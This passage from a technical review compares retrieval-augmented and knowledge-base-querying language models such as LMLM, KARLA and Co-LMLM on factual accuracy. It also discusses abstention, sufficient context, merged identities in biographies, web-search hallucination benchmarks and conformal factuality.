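| LMLM, 382M | 31.9% | 32.7% | 33.7 | 11 |
| Llama-2-7B | 34.0% | 35.1% | 33.9 | 12 |

LMLM made about as many claims as the ordinary model and got twice as many right. It came close to Llama-2-7B, which has about eighteen times as many parameters. Even so, two-thirds of its claims had no support.

Sample biographies of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura help explain why. The ordinary 382M model described "Ko Itakura" as an album by the singer Koda Kumi. LMLM retrieved his position, national team and date of birth. It then queried the database for the year he joined his club and received the club's name, Kawasaki Frontale. The sentence required a year, so the model wrote "2013", which did not come from any lookup. It also wrote, without a query, that he had played baseball when he was young.

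The wrong answer about the club probably comes from how LMLM matches queries. The annotating model named relations freely and produced 8.5 million different ones, so an exact match would often fail even when the fact is in the database. A program therefore converts the query and the stored entries into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and returns the closest entry if its cosine similarity is at least 0.6. This lets "birth date" match "date of birth". But "joined club year" is also close to "joined club", so the program can return a related fact when the right one is missing.

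Zhao and colleagues also tried allowing only queries that exist in the database. The 382M model's FActScore fell from 31.9% to 23.5%, mostly because of the length penalty. Without the penalty, precision hardly changed (32.7% to 31.3%), while the number of claims fell from 33.7 to 28.1, so the restriction mainly reduced recall. For a 176M model, precision fell from 32.4% to 23.9% while the number of claims rose. The researchers suspect that the database was too small for such a tight restriction.

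They also compared LMLM with RAG, using two 355-million-parameter GPT-2 models. One was an LMLM, and the other was OpenAI's original model, which received the four most relevant 100-word passages from Wikipedia.

| Test | GPT-2 alone | GPT-2 with RAG | LMLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FActScore) | 15.2% | 20.1% | 23.9% |
| Questions about little-known subjects (PopQA) | 19.1% | 37.5% | 52.0% |
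| Sentence completion (T-REx) | 28.4% | 75.8% | 58.7% |

RAG lost on biographies and short questions but won easily on sentence completion. The final version of the study, *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2026), attributes this win to the test sentences, which come word for word from Wikipedia, so a search of Wikipedia can find the exact sentence the model has to complete. The biography result has little bearing on current RAG systems, because GPT-2 dates from 2019 and, as the researchers point out, small models often struggle to use retrieved passages.

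### When nothing in the database matches

If no entry reaches 0.6, the program returns "unknown" and LMLM continues from there. Zhao and colleagues had not trained the model for this, so it may still write a date after "unknown". They left better handling of failed lookups to future work. In the final version, they present such failures as an advantage because a program can detect them, whereas a RAG model typically falls back on its parametric knowledge without any signal. The signal helps a reader only if the system acts on it, for example by leaving the fact out.

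The same group's next system gave up the "unknown". Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, replaced written queries with vectors taken directly from the model's internal state, and replaced the triples with about 240 million short pieces of text. If nothing in the database has a similarity of at least 0.7, the model writes the fact itself. With 360 million parameters, Co-LMLM had a FActScore of 34.2%, compared with 22.9% for a rebuilt LMLM and 10.0% for an ordinary model. (The rebuilt LMLM's score is not comparable with the earlier 31.9%, because the prompt, the number of people and the judge were different.)

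### KARLA: starting from an existing knowledge base

LMLM's database comes from its training text. Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) designed *KARLA* for users who already have a knowledge base and want the model's facts to come from it. They fine-tuned existing Qwen3 models to query YAGO, a general knowledge base with 109 million facts about 49 million entities.

KARLA has a special token for each of 99 relations in YAGO. To state the population of Paris, the model writes the population token and then "Paris", marked as the subject. A program finds Paris in YAGO and inserts 2,047,602. If the answer is a person, place or thing, the program can add a short description of it, which helps when the name is new to the model.

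Because each relation has its own token, the model cannot query a relation that YAGO lacks. When Crespin and colleagues let it write out relation names instead, between 4% and 11% of its queries on PopQA used a name that did not exist.

They did not annotate existing text, because rare relations would have appeared too seldom for the model to learn them. Instead, they generated the training text from YAGO:

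1. A program picks the relation it has used least so far, and a random entity that has a value for it.
2. It adds up to six more facts about the same entity.
3. GPT-5 mini turns the facts into an encyclopedia-style paragraph and marks each value.
4. A check confirms that every fact is present and that its value is worded exactly as in YAGO. If not, GPT-5 mini gets up to two more attempts.

This produced 36,929 paragraphs, in which each relation appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 times. As with LMLM, the training loss ignores the returned values.

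Crespin and colleagues also instructed GPT-5 mini to add general world knowledge to the paragraphs so that they would read naturally. In their example, the film director Giuseppe Tornatore is "Italian" and his birthplace, Bagheria, is "a small town in Sicily", although neither detail was among the facts supplied. A model trained on such paragraphs may learn to add similar details without a query, just as models trained on WikiBio learned to add facts that their infoboxes lacked. The instructions for a second, biomedical knowledge base forbade unsupported facts.

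### Guessing after a failed query

The training paragraphs use only facts that YAGO contains, so every query in them would succeed. To prepare the model for missing facts, Crespin and colleagues replaced the answers to 10% of the queries with a failure token, which taught the model to finish the sentence from its parametric knowledge. When KARLA is in use, the same token appears whenever YAGO has no value for the query.

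SlotSum's Predict strategy did the same, while Discard left the slot empty. One KARLA experiment gives a rough idea of how often such guesses are right. Crespin and colleagues emptied the knowledge base so that every query failed. The FActScore of the 4-billion-parameter version then fell from 58.9% to 33.8%, and the share of PopQA questions it answered correctly fell from 80.9% to 24.7%.

At those rates, a guess usually lowers the precision of a biography. Its effect on F1 depends on how many facts the biography should contain. The 4B model makes about 41 claims, 24 of them supported. With a target of 26 facts, the number that Song and colleagues used for biographies, a guess raises F1 only if its chance of being right exceeds

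24/(41 + 26) = 36%.

KARLA's guesses fall short of this threshold, so leaving the facts out would score better. With a target of 60 facts, the threshold drops to 24% and the guesses roughly break even or help. However, the 33.8% figure probably overstates their accuracy, because it covers all the claims in a biography, including easy ones, while the facts that YAGO lacks are likely to be more obscure than average.

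The failure token marks where the model guessed. A program could use it to show the reader which statements rest on the model's memory, much as Solatorio's scheme leaves unverified numbers unmarked. Deleting the guess is harder, because the model has already written the words before it, and they would be left as a fragment like SlotSum's "( born )". One solution might be to train the model on sentences that continue without the fact after a failed query, but neither team tested this. The token also covers only facts that the model tried to look up. If the model writes "Italian" without a query, no failure token appears.

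### KARLA against the same facts in the prompt

A simpler way to use a knowledge base is to put the facts in the model's input before it writes. Crespin and colleagues call their version 1-hop graph RAG. A program finds the person in YAGO, turns every fact with that person as its subject into a short line of text, and places the lines above the request. The table gives the FActScore for the first 100 biographies and the average number of claims for the two grounded systems.

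| Model size | Base model | KARLA, emptied knowledge base | KARLA | Graph RAG | Claims, KARLA | Claims, graph RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 22.8% | 23.2% | 53.0% | 53.1% | 40.5 | 31.4 |
| 1.7B | 23.7% | 29.1% | 53.7% | 55.5% | 42.8 | 30.1 |
| 4B | 24.2% | 33.8% | 58.9% | 56.8% | 41.2 | 32.9 |
| 8B | 26.4% | 35.9% | 57.3% | 58.2% | 39.4 | 30.3 |

Crespin and colleagues write that the full KARLA outperforms graph RAG on both biographies and PopQA, but in their own results graph RAG scores higher on biographies at three of the four sizes. The gaps are between 0.1 and 2.1 points, too small to separate the systems on 100 people. Feldman and colleagues give margins of error of up to about three points either way for a similar test on 183 people.

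KARLA made eight to thirteen more claims per biography than graph RAG, at about the same precision. At 4B, KARLA made about 24 supported and 17 unsupported claims, compared with 19 and 14 for graph RAG. KARLA made about five or six more supported claims at every model size, so it probably had higher recall, although the study did not check the biographies against a list of facts.

Having all of the person's YAGO facts in its input seems to have made graph RAG's model more cautious, as Crespin and colleagues also observe, and this may be why it made fewer claims. The lack of fine-tuning on encyclopedia-style paragraphs is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the base model had no such training either and still made about 39 claims.

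Before KARLA's model starts writing, a program finds the person in YAGO and adds a short description to the prompt. The result depends heavily on this description. Without it, the 4B model's FActScore fell from 58.9% to 39.1%, and the 0.6B model's fell from 53.0% to 24.5%, barely above the base model. The model needs this information to choose sensible queries, which differ for a footballer and a chemist. A knowledge base without good descriptions might therefore help much less, even if it contains the same facts.

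On PopQA, which has 1,399 questions about little-known subjects, KARLA's accuracy ranged from 78.6% to 80.9% across the four model sizes, compared with 54.5% to 58.7% for graph RAG and 16.4% to 27.3% for the base models. The description mattered less here. Without it, KARLA still beat graph RAG at every size, though only by a point and a half at 0.6B.

Even the smallest KARLA model also scored well above LMLM, whose best results were 31.9% on biographies (382M model) and 52.0% on PopQA (355M model). (The KARLA study attributes these scores to the wrong LMLM models.) The comparison is weak evidence about the two query methods, because Qwen3 started with much broader training than LMLM, and YAGO is cleaner than LMLM's database, which language models extracted from Wikipedia.

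### When the knowledge base contradicts the model

A model can answer a question correctly from either the database or its memory. To tell which it used, Crespin and colleagues gave each of 400 entities all the facts of another entity of the same type. Bulgaria, for instance, received Slovakia's population, leader and founding date. They asked 1,072 questions whose correct answers were the altered values.

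With the 4B model, KARLA gave the altered value 96.1% of the time, compared with 87.3% for graph RAG. The next table splits the results by how popular each entity is on Wikipedia.

| Popularity of the entity | KARLA | Graph RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 97.3% | 89.1% |
| Second quarter | 95.9% | 93.2% |
| Third quarter | 95.6% | 92.3% |
| Highest quarter | 95.6% | 77.8% |

Graph RAG did worst on the best-known entities, where the model's own memory is strongest. When asked what the people of Bulgaria are called, it answered "Bulgarians", although the input gave the Arabic word for Slovaks. It dated Bulgaria's creation to 1 January 1946, although the input gave 1 January 1993, and Crespin and colleagues note that 1946 is not the real date either. KARLA's model has less opportunity to ignore the supplied value because the program inserts it exactly where the sentence needs it. Most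 of KARLA's remaining errors came from choosing the wrong relation or entity.

Crespin and colleagues also trained ordinary models on the altered facts, which took hundreds of steps. KARLA needed no such training because the researchers only had to replace its knowledge base. LMLM's facts can also be changed without retraining. Zhao and colleagues removed facts about invented authors by deleting the database entries, and the model then behaved much like one that had never learned them.

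Graph RAG's weakness may be smaller in larger models, since altered facts barely lowered faithfulness in Kochelka and colleagues' tests. Crespin and colleagues also warn that graph RAG's overall score depends on the wording of the prompt. Every question in their test had an answer in the knowledge base, so the test does not show how either system responds when the answer is missing.

### Wrong person, wrong value

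A query can also return the wrong fact. Feldman and colleagues examined 100 PopQA answers from a version of Co-LMLM trained on general web text and found 45 errors. In 32, the model queried at the right point but the database returned a result that did not contain the answer. In 12, the model never queried the database for the needed fact. In the remaining case, it received the right answer but did not state it.

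Many titles and names are ambiguous. Asked who wrote *Rage*, Co-LMLM retrieved Bob Woodward, but the expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman. At least five books have that title. In a biography, the same mistake could give one person another's birthplace, and the false statement would have a genuine database entry as its source.

KARLA tries to prevent this in two steps. A search finds the ten most likely entities in YAGO, and a small language model uses the surrounding text to choose among them. Removing the second step changed PopQA accuracy by only about one point, but the researchers had already replaced ambiguous names in the questions with Wikipedia titles. They expect identification to matter much more in real use.

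The model can also pick the wrong relation. On new paragraphs of the kind used in training, the 4B model named the right subject in 99.7% of its queries but the right relation in only 91.2%, partly because several relations can fit the same sentence.

When a relation has several correct values, KARLA inserts one at random. Crespin and colleagues defend this with the example of a sentence about Elvis Presley, which is true whichever of his awards it names. Random choice works less well when the values differ in importance or date. A biography might mention a minor prize and leave out a Nobel, which doesn't reduce precision but greatly reduces recall weighted by importance. If the knowledge base lists both current and former employers, KARLA could complete "she now works at" with a former one.

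Co-LMLM missed 12 facts because it never queried the database for them, so these losses of recall are unrelated to the database's coverage. When asked who wrote the screenplay of *Mary's Ankle*, the model looked up the film's year, genre and director but not its screenwriter. Forcing a query before the answer produced the right name. Across all 1,399 questions, however, forced queries corrected 101 answers but made 63 correct answers wrong.

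### What the database does not contain

A database can lack a fact because nobody has entered it or because no relation in the database can express it. KARLA's relations are fixed at training, so adding a new one requires retraining the model. Even a long list of relations is unlikely to cover how Mary I of England regained her place in the succession. LMLM can use any relation name, but it too stores only short facts about entities, which Zhao and colleagues list as a limitation.

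Google's DataGemma models are an early example of how much coverage matters. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 27 billion parameters, to write a question beside each statistic in their answers. A program sent the question to Data Commons, which holds more than 250 billion data points from sources such as the United Nations and national census bureaus. The program then printed the result next to the model's own figure so that the reader could compare them.

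The researchers tested the models with 101 requests, 96 of which concerned public statistics. They reported that Data Commons answered only 23% to 24% of the models' questions, but their counts imply 46% for the smaller model (366 of 793) and 28% for the larger one (114 of 407). Either way, most questions got no answer, mainly because Data Commons did not have the data. This was the case for 30.0% of the smaller model's questions and 36.6% of the larger one's.

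When Data Commons returned a statistic, it was right about 58% of the time, while the models' own figures in the same places were right only 5% and 17% of the time. Many of Data Commons' wrong statistics were related figures, often returned because it lacked the right one. LMLM's fuzzy matching also produces a false statement instead of a blank when the data is missing.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also built a RAG version, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro received whole tables from Data Commons before answering.

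| | Gemini 1.5 Pro alone | With tables, 9B query model | With tables, 27B query model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers containing statistics | 9% | 24% | 29% |
| Number of statistics | 28 | 210 | 190 |
| Accuracy of the statistics | 39% | 98.6% | 98.9% |

The tables raised both the number of statistics and their accuracy, so grounding required no trade-off where the data existed. But more than 70% of the answers contained no statistics from Data Commons. Gemini's conclusions from the figures were less reliable than the figures themselves, and only 72% to 76% of them were correct. One answer treated a median age of 35 as evidence of a large population of young professionals and families.

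Data Commons also covered some places better than others, with over 180,000 statistical variables for the United States, far fewer for other wealthy countries and fewer still for the rest of the world. A system that omits unsupported figures would therefore describe American towns more fully than Kenyan ones, while a system that guesses them would make more errors about the Kenyan towns.

Feldman and colleagues narrowed the gaps in Co-LMLM's database by adding text from the general web, which expanded it from 240 million entries to 2.2 billion. The model became much better at predicting web pages, because Wikipedia alone had covered too little of their content. Its predictions of encyclopedia text barely changed.

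A model can also use retrieved passages alongside its lookups. Adding four Wikipedia passages to Co-LMLM's input raised its accuracy from 54.5% to 86.5% on sentence completion, but only from 50.6% to 51.8% on PopQA. An ordinary model with the same passages did equally well on sentence completion but reached only 33.9% on PopQA.

*Search From the Start* (2026) replaces the database with text search, which can draw on sources as broad as the internet. Its models, with 360 million to 3.3 billion parameters, learn to search from the beginning of their training. They did better on knowledge-intensive tasks than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation, and they kept an advantage after both kinds were trained further to use search. Searching text gives a model access to facts that do not fit a fixed relation, but the model must then find the fact in the passage or recognise that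 it is not there.

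## Retrieved passages that lack the needed fact

A text search rarely signals a missing fact as clearly as a failed database query does. Most retrieval systems return the passages that best match the request, which may discuss the right person at length without giving a birth date. In tests from 2024, leading models often answered wrongly in this situation instead of abstaining. Models from late 2025 made far fewer errors with web search than without it, but they still attributed details to sources that did not contain them.

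### Where a fact can be lost or invented

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, used a typical RAG system to write biographies. It has four steps:

1. Collect the documents, known as the corpus, and split them into short passages. Chiang and Lee used a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, in passages of 100 words.
2. Search the corpus for the passages that best match the request. The query was "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name, and the program kept the top five passages.
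3. Add the passages to the model's input, with an instruction to use only them.
4. Have the model write the biography and cite the passages it used.

A fact can go missing at any of these steps. The corpus may not contain it. A 2018 copy of Wikipedia, for example, cannot record a death in 2022. The corpus may contain it in a passage that ranks sixth, below the cutoff for what the model receives. Or the model may receive the fact but overlook it, misread it or override it from memory, as graph RAG's model did with the altered facts about Bulgaria.

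### Checking whether the passages are enough

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wanted to know how many RAG errors come from passages that lack the answer and how many from models that fail to use an answer that is there. Earlier researchers had mostly checked whether the passages were relevant, which is a looser test because an account of someone's career is relevant to a question about their birthplace but may not answer it.

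Under their definition, a question Q with passages C has sufficient context if and only if

there is an answer A′ that is plausible for Q given the information in C.

"Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. The definition does not mention the correct answer, so a program can apply it before anyone knows the answer. It also allows a sufficient passage to be wrong. A web page that gives Monperrus's birth year as 1978 is sufficient for a question about when he was born, even if that year is wrong.

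Their examples show how strict the definition is. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. The passage becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. A passage saying that Bob's mother was born in New York does not establish where Bob was born.

The researchers prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to label thousands of cases. They tested it on 115 human-labeled questions chosen to be difficult, many with passages that mentioned the person in the question but didn't answer it. Gemini's labels matched the human labels in 93.0% of cases when the prompt included one worked example, and in 87.0% when it didn't. Searching the passages for the correct answer matched the human labels in 80.9% of cases, but this method requires already knowing the answer. With so few questions, Gemini's true accuracy could be several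 percentage points higher or lower.

They then applied the labels to three sets of questions. FreshQA has questions about changing facts, with web pages chosen by hand to support the answers. HotPotQA and Musique contain many questions that require several facts. On Musique, 55.4% of the questions lacked sufficient context, although each had 20 passages and came from the subset labeled answerable. Across the datasets, the share of questions with sufficient context rose modestly when the limit on supplied text went from 2,000 tokens to 6,000, and hardly at all from 6,000 to 10,000.

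### Wrong answers where a model could abstain

The main comparison covered Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Gemma 27B, all now well out of date. When the passages were insufficient, every model often gave wrong answers. Joren and colleagues found that models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, especially when the question required several facts. Claude abstained more than Gemini and GPT-4o but also gave fewer correct answers. Gemma gave far more wrong answers than the others on two of the three datasets.

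The leading models still answered 35% to 62% of these questions correctly, and either answered the rest incorrectly or abstained. Joren and colleagues think most of the correct answers came from parametric knowledge, since the models also got many questions right without any passages. Some questions were easy to guess, such as whether there would be a total eclipse in the United States that year. In other cases, the passages supplied part of the answer. One question asked who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. According to the passages, this was a video game and Walt Disney had voiced Mickey Mouse, so the model only had to connect the two.

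Biographies offer fewer such opportunities, since little else about a person predicts their birth date. Guesses about a little-known person are therefore probably correct well below 35% of the time.

The models also made mistakes when the passages were sufficient, and a better search would not remove these errors. Wrong answers again usually outnumbered abstentions. Sometimes a model failed to combine two facts or made an arithmetic error. In other cases the passage contradicted the dataset's answer, so the model may have reported its source correctly.

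Adding passages also made the models less likely to abstain.

| Model | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Joren and colleagues suggest that any added text, even text without the answer, may make a model more confident. These figures can't establish that, because they combine cases where the passages contain enough information to answer the question with cases where they don't. A model should abstain less when it has the answer, and the share of correct answers did rise. Gemini's 100% looks more like a response to the wording of the prompt than a judgement about each question. A stronger test would compare abstention with and without passages, using only the questions whose passages lack the needed information.

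### Trading questions answered for accuracy

A model could abstain whenever the passages are insufficient. This would prevent wrong answers, but it would also discard the 35% to 62% of answers that were correct. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its own answer.

They measured confidence in two ways. For open models, they sampled 20 answers to each question and asked the model five times whether an answer was correct. This would have cost too much with commercial models, so they asked those for their two most likely answers and a probability for each. A smaller model, FLAMe, processed the passages in blocks of 1,600 tokens and labeled them sufficient if any single block was. This rule could miss an answer that depends on facts in two different blocks.

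A logistic regression then combined the two signals. In its standard form, it estimates

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × confidence + c × sufficient)))

where "sufficient" is 1 or 0, and the program learns a, b and c from past answers. The system gives its answer if the estimate reaches a chosen threshold and otherwise abstains. Because this happens outside the language model, a developer can change the threshold without retraining anything. A medical service might set it high, and a tool for brainstorming might set it low.

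Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and tends to raise selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are correct. For questions with one answer each, selective accuracy equals precision, and multiplying it by coverage gives recall. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 70% of those 80 right. That gives 56 correct answers, 24 wrong ones, and a recall of 0.56. If a better signal raises selective accuracy to 75% at the same coverage, the system gives 60 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, so both precision and recall improve.

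Adding the sufficiency label to confidence raised selective accuracy by 2% to 10% over confidence alone for the Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. On HotPotQA, Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more than 5% when answering about 70% of the questions, and Gemma gained more than 10%, but only at high thresholds, where it answered relatively few. On Musique, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time, the label had no weight in the regression, and there was no gain.

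The researchers also fine-tuned models on examples in which "I don't know" replaced the original answer. Many of these models gave more correct answers, but they still answered wrongly more often than they abstained. Fine-tuning could make one model, Mistral 3, abstain more often, but it then gave fewer correct answers.

All these experiments used short-answer questions, and Joren and colleagues note that summaries may behave differently. A biography writer could treat each slot as a separate question and check whether the passages are enough to answer it, but Joren and colleagues did not test this.

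### Two people with one name

Passages can be sufficient and still lead a model to write a false biography. In one of Joren and colleagues' examples, the question is what sport Mia plays, and the passages describe a Mia from New York who plays basketball and another from California who plays volleyball. They count these passages as sufficient because a careful answer can cover each possibility, but the model still has to keep the two people apart.

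Chiang and Lee tested this with 500 names that belong to more than one person on Wikipedia. One of them, Dick Hanley, is the name of both an Olympic medal-winning swimmer born on 19 February 1936 and an American football player and coach who died at Stanford University Hospital on 16 December 1970. Given passages from Wikipedia, Llama-13b-chat wrote a single biography of a swimmer born in 1936 who died at Stanford in 1970.

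The swimmer died in 2022, after the date of the Wikipedia copy, so no passage could have contained his date of death, and the model gave another man's instead. Each of the six claims that Chiang and Lee list from this biography still has support on one of the two pages, so they give it a FActScore of 100%. Citations would not reveal the mistake either, since every claim can cite a genuine passage.

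Their revised score, D-FActScore, checks the claims about each person together:

1. Group the claims according to whom a reader would take them to be about, using only what the text says.
2. For each group, find the real person who best matches its claims.
3. Count a claim as supported only if the information about that person supports it.

D-FActScore is then the share of all claims that pass. A reader would take the six claims about Hanley to describe one person, and the best match is the swimmer. His page supports the birth date, the nationality and the two claims about swimming, but not the date or place of death, so the score is 4/6, or 67%.

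A biography of John Hemming combined three people: an explorer, a former pupil of Clapham Grammar School and a physics graduate of Magdalen College, Oxford. Its FActScore was 100%, but its D-FActScore was 71%. The model also wrote about two men named Joseph F. Smith, but clearly introduced one as a church president and the other as a politician from Pennsylvania. Both scores for that text were 87%, because the reader could tell which claims belonged to whom.

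Four open models from 2023 tended to merge people in this way. ChatGPT had much higher D-FActScores than the two open models whose biographies human annotators annotated. The passages came with their Wikipedia titles, which sometimes included a label such as "(Swimmer)", so the models often had enough information to tell the people apart. The results for these older models do not show how often current ones make the same mistake.

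When the retrieved passages cover several people with the same name, Chiang and Lee recommend describing all of them. This shows the user that the name is ambiguous and makes the answer more likely to include the right person. A system that picks one person may write an accurate biography of someone the user did not ask about.

### A source that covers only part of the subject

Some subjects have little coverage in any source, and sources can be out of date. Williams (2026) met both problems in *Faithful by Design*, which tested summaries of 200 completed clinical trials in cancer, mental health and diabetes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote separate summaries of every trial for doctors, patients and insurers, giving 1,800 in total.

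In the basic version, the models received the trial's record, including its results, and an instruction to add nothing. In the retrieval version, they also received ten abstracts of published papers as background. Williams had planned to find these abstracts with a knowledge graph that links papers to the drugs and diseases they mention. But the graph's data ended in December 2020, and it had entries for only 7,812 of the 13,746 abstracts (56.8%). A search for the cancer drug trastuzumab found two papers, and searches for pembrolizumab and bevacizumab found none.

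Williams therefore switched to a search by similarity of meaning, which covered all the abstracts. The graph only moved a paper up the ranking when the paper shared a drug or disease with the trial. Papers without graph entries could still appear, but they couldn't move up this way, which probably put research on newer cancer treatments at a disadvantage.

A small language model estimated how strongly the trial record supported each sentence in the summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without retrieval, the average score was 0.160 for GPT-4o, 0.165 for Claude and 0.251 for Gemini. With retrieval, the average rose by 0.0125. The share of sentences that the record probably supported rose by 0.0130, or about one sentence in 77. Both increases were statistically significant, but with 1,800 pairs of summaries, even very small effects can be significant.

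It is also unclear whether the summaries written with retrieval contained fewer unsupported claims. One annotator had rated 51 of the summaries written without retrieval from 1 (worst) to 3 (best). Unsupported claims were the worst problem, averaging 1.55. But the automatic support score had almost no correlation with these ratings (−0.058), so a higher score is poor evidence that unsupported claims had decreased. The annotator did not rate the summaries written with retrieval. Such ratings could have shown whether the abstracts reduced unsupported claims or introduced new ones, and whether the summaries left out fewer results.

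The trial record already gave the models the main facts, so retrieval had less to add than it would when a model has to write about a person from memory alone. The result is therefore weak evidence about RAG in general.

### Web search in newer models

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested models on 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model asked follow-up questions, so each conversation had up to three answers. Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for each factual claim. A judging program then found the source, read its full text where possible and checked whether it contained the claim.

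The table gives the share of claims that failed. For programming, it gives the share of answers containing an invented package, function or similar error. The models date from late 2025, so current ones may do better.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
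| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search lowered the average error rate of both models and halved Claude's. In two of the eight comparisons, the rate rose by two or three percentage points with search. With about 1,500 claims per model on law and 600 answers on programming, changes of that size could easily be chance. Without search, GPT-5.2's error rate on legal cases differed by more than that between reasoning settings, from 25.7% at the highest to 33.5% at the middle one.

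These rates are much higher than typical error rates for biographies, partly because a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a failure. Fan and colleagues reported the two kinds of failure separately for research questions.

| Model | Wrong or missing source | Content not in the source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
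| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search nearly eliminated invented sources, but the models still attributed unsupported details to real ones. For example, one model cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA and said that the benchmark's questions covered time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time.

This happens partly because a search can find a document without giving the model its contents. Many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedic pages, which may be why Claude's citations were more reliable. A model that has seen only a title or a short extract may add details it has not read. In a biography, for example, it might find the person's university page but invent the year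 of their doctorate.

Earlier answers also caused errors because they became part of the model's input. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later in the conversation. On legal cases and other subjects that required citations, error rates generally rose with each turn.

In a sample of just over 120 claims, the judging program agreed with two human annotators on 97.0% of its verdicts about sources and 87.9% of its verdicts about content. The annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content verdicts, so the large differences in the tables are more reliable than the small ones.

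HalluHard does not measure recall, so a model can lower its error rate by making only a few safe claims. Fan and colleagues argue that sampling up to five claims from each answer keeps a model from benefiting by saying less, but sampling only equalises the number of claims they check.

They also ran a smaller experiment with 350 short questions on obscure subjects. Some asked about real but little-known artworks and research papers, and others about ones the researchers had invented. The models tended to abstain on the invented items and guess on the little-known ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a real but obscure item leaves enough traces in the training data to encourage a guess, but too few to make it reliable. An obscure person with a few web pages may pose the same problem, since the model recognises the name but lacks most of the facts.

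### Do tests without search still matter?

Many tests of factual accuracy give the model no sources. Some developers and users consider these tests out of date because people mostly use models that can search the web. PerplexityAI's lead in the 2023 biography tests was an early sign of how much search can help, and newer results are stronger. According to Fan and colleagues, GPT-5-thinking with search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, close to the limit set by mistakes in the test.

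OpenAI tested seven models from the GPT-5 period on FActScore's biographies and reported error rates from 3.7% to 37.7% without browsing, and from 1.0% to 5.7% for five of them with browsing. Even if the two models left out had the highest error rates without browsing, the average for the other five fell from 5.5% to 3.0%, and the true reduction may have been larger.

These results suggest that tests without search overstate how often people see errors on well-documented subjects. But HalluHard found failure rates of about 30% or more on obscure or detailed questions, even with search.

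A model also has to recognise when it needs to search. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) argue that a model with a good sense of the limits of its knowledge is better suited to tool use, because it can hand off the questions it cannot answer. Their test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which models answer without sources. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point and declining scores zero, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when its answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

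The test reports accuracy separately from its "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly, answers 10% wrongly and declines 30% has a hallucination rate of 25%. If it guessed on the questions it had declined and got them all wrong, its accuracy would still be 60%, but its hallucination rate would be 100%.

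Different models lead on accuracy and hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking firm that runs the test, lists Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model on the original version, at 67%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. It can achieve this by declining almost every question it would otherwise get wrong, even if it answers few correctly.

Artificial Analysis reports that the lowest hallucination rates on version 1.1 are 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. These figures are not comparable with those from the original version. A current leading model can therefore decline most of the questions it cannot answer, at least when it has no sources.

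Retrieving text may change how often a model abstains. Joren and colleagues found that, of the three leading models, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained most often without passages and least often with them. Claude and GPT-4o stayed in the same order relative to each other. Someone using a test without sources to choose the most cautious model for a RAG system would have picked Gemini, although it declined only 18.6% of questions with passages.

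Tests without search are useful, but they can't replace tests in which the search returns plausible passages that lack the answer. Joren and colleagues' sufficiency labels can be used to build such tests, because they identify these cases without anyone needing to know the answers first.

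## Deleting doubtful claims or making them less specific

Joren and colleagues' system either answers a question or abstains, which suits questions with one answer. A biography contains dozens of claims, and discarding it because of one doubtful date would waste the rest. A program can instead edit the text claim by claim after the model has written it. Conformal factuality deletes claims until the remaining text has a chosen probability of being entirely correct, which can leave almost nothing when that probability is set high. Selective abstraction keeps more of the text by replacing doubtful claims with less specific ones, but the result may be too vague to be useful.

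### Choosing a cut-off with a guarantee

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) adapts conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a rough confidence score into a guarantee about errors. GPT-4 writes a text and splits it into atomic claims. A program scores each claim and deletes those that score below a cut-off. GPT-4 then merges the remaining claims into prose.

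To set the cut-off, people first check every claim in a set of calibration texts. For each text, the program finds the lowest cut-off that leaves only correct claims. This is the score of the highest-scoring false claim, since the program has to delete that claim and everything below it. With n calibration texts, the program sorts these n cut-offs and uses the k-th smallest, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

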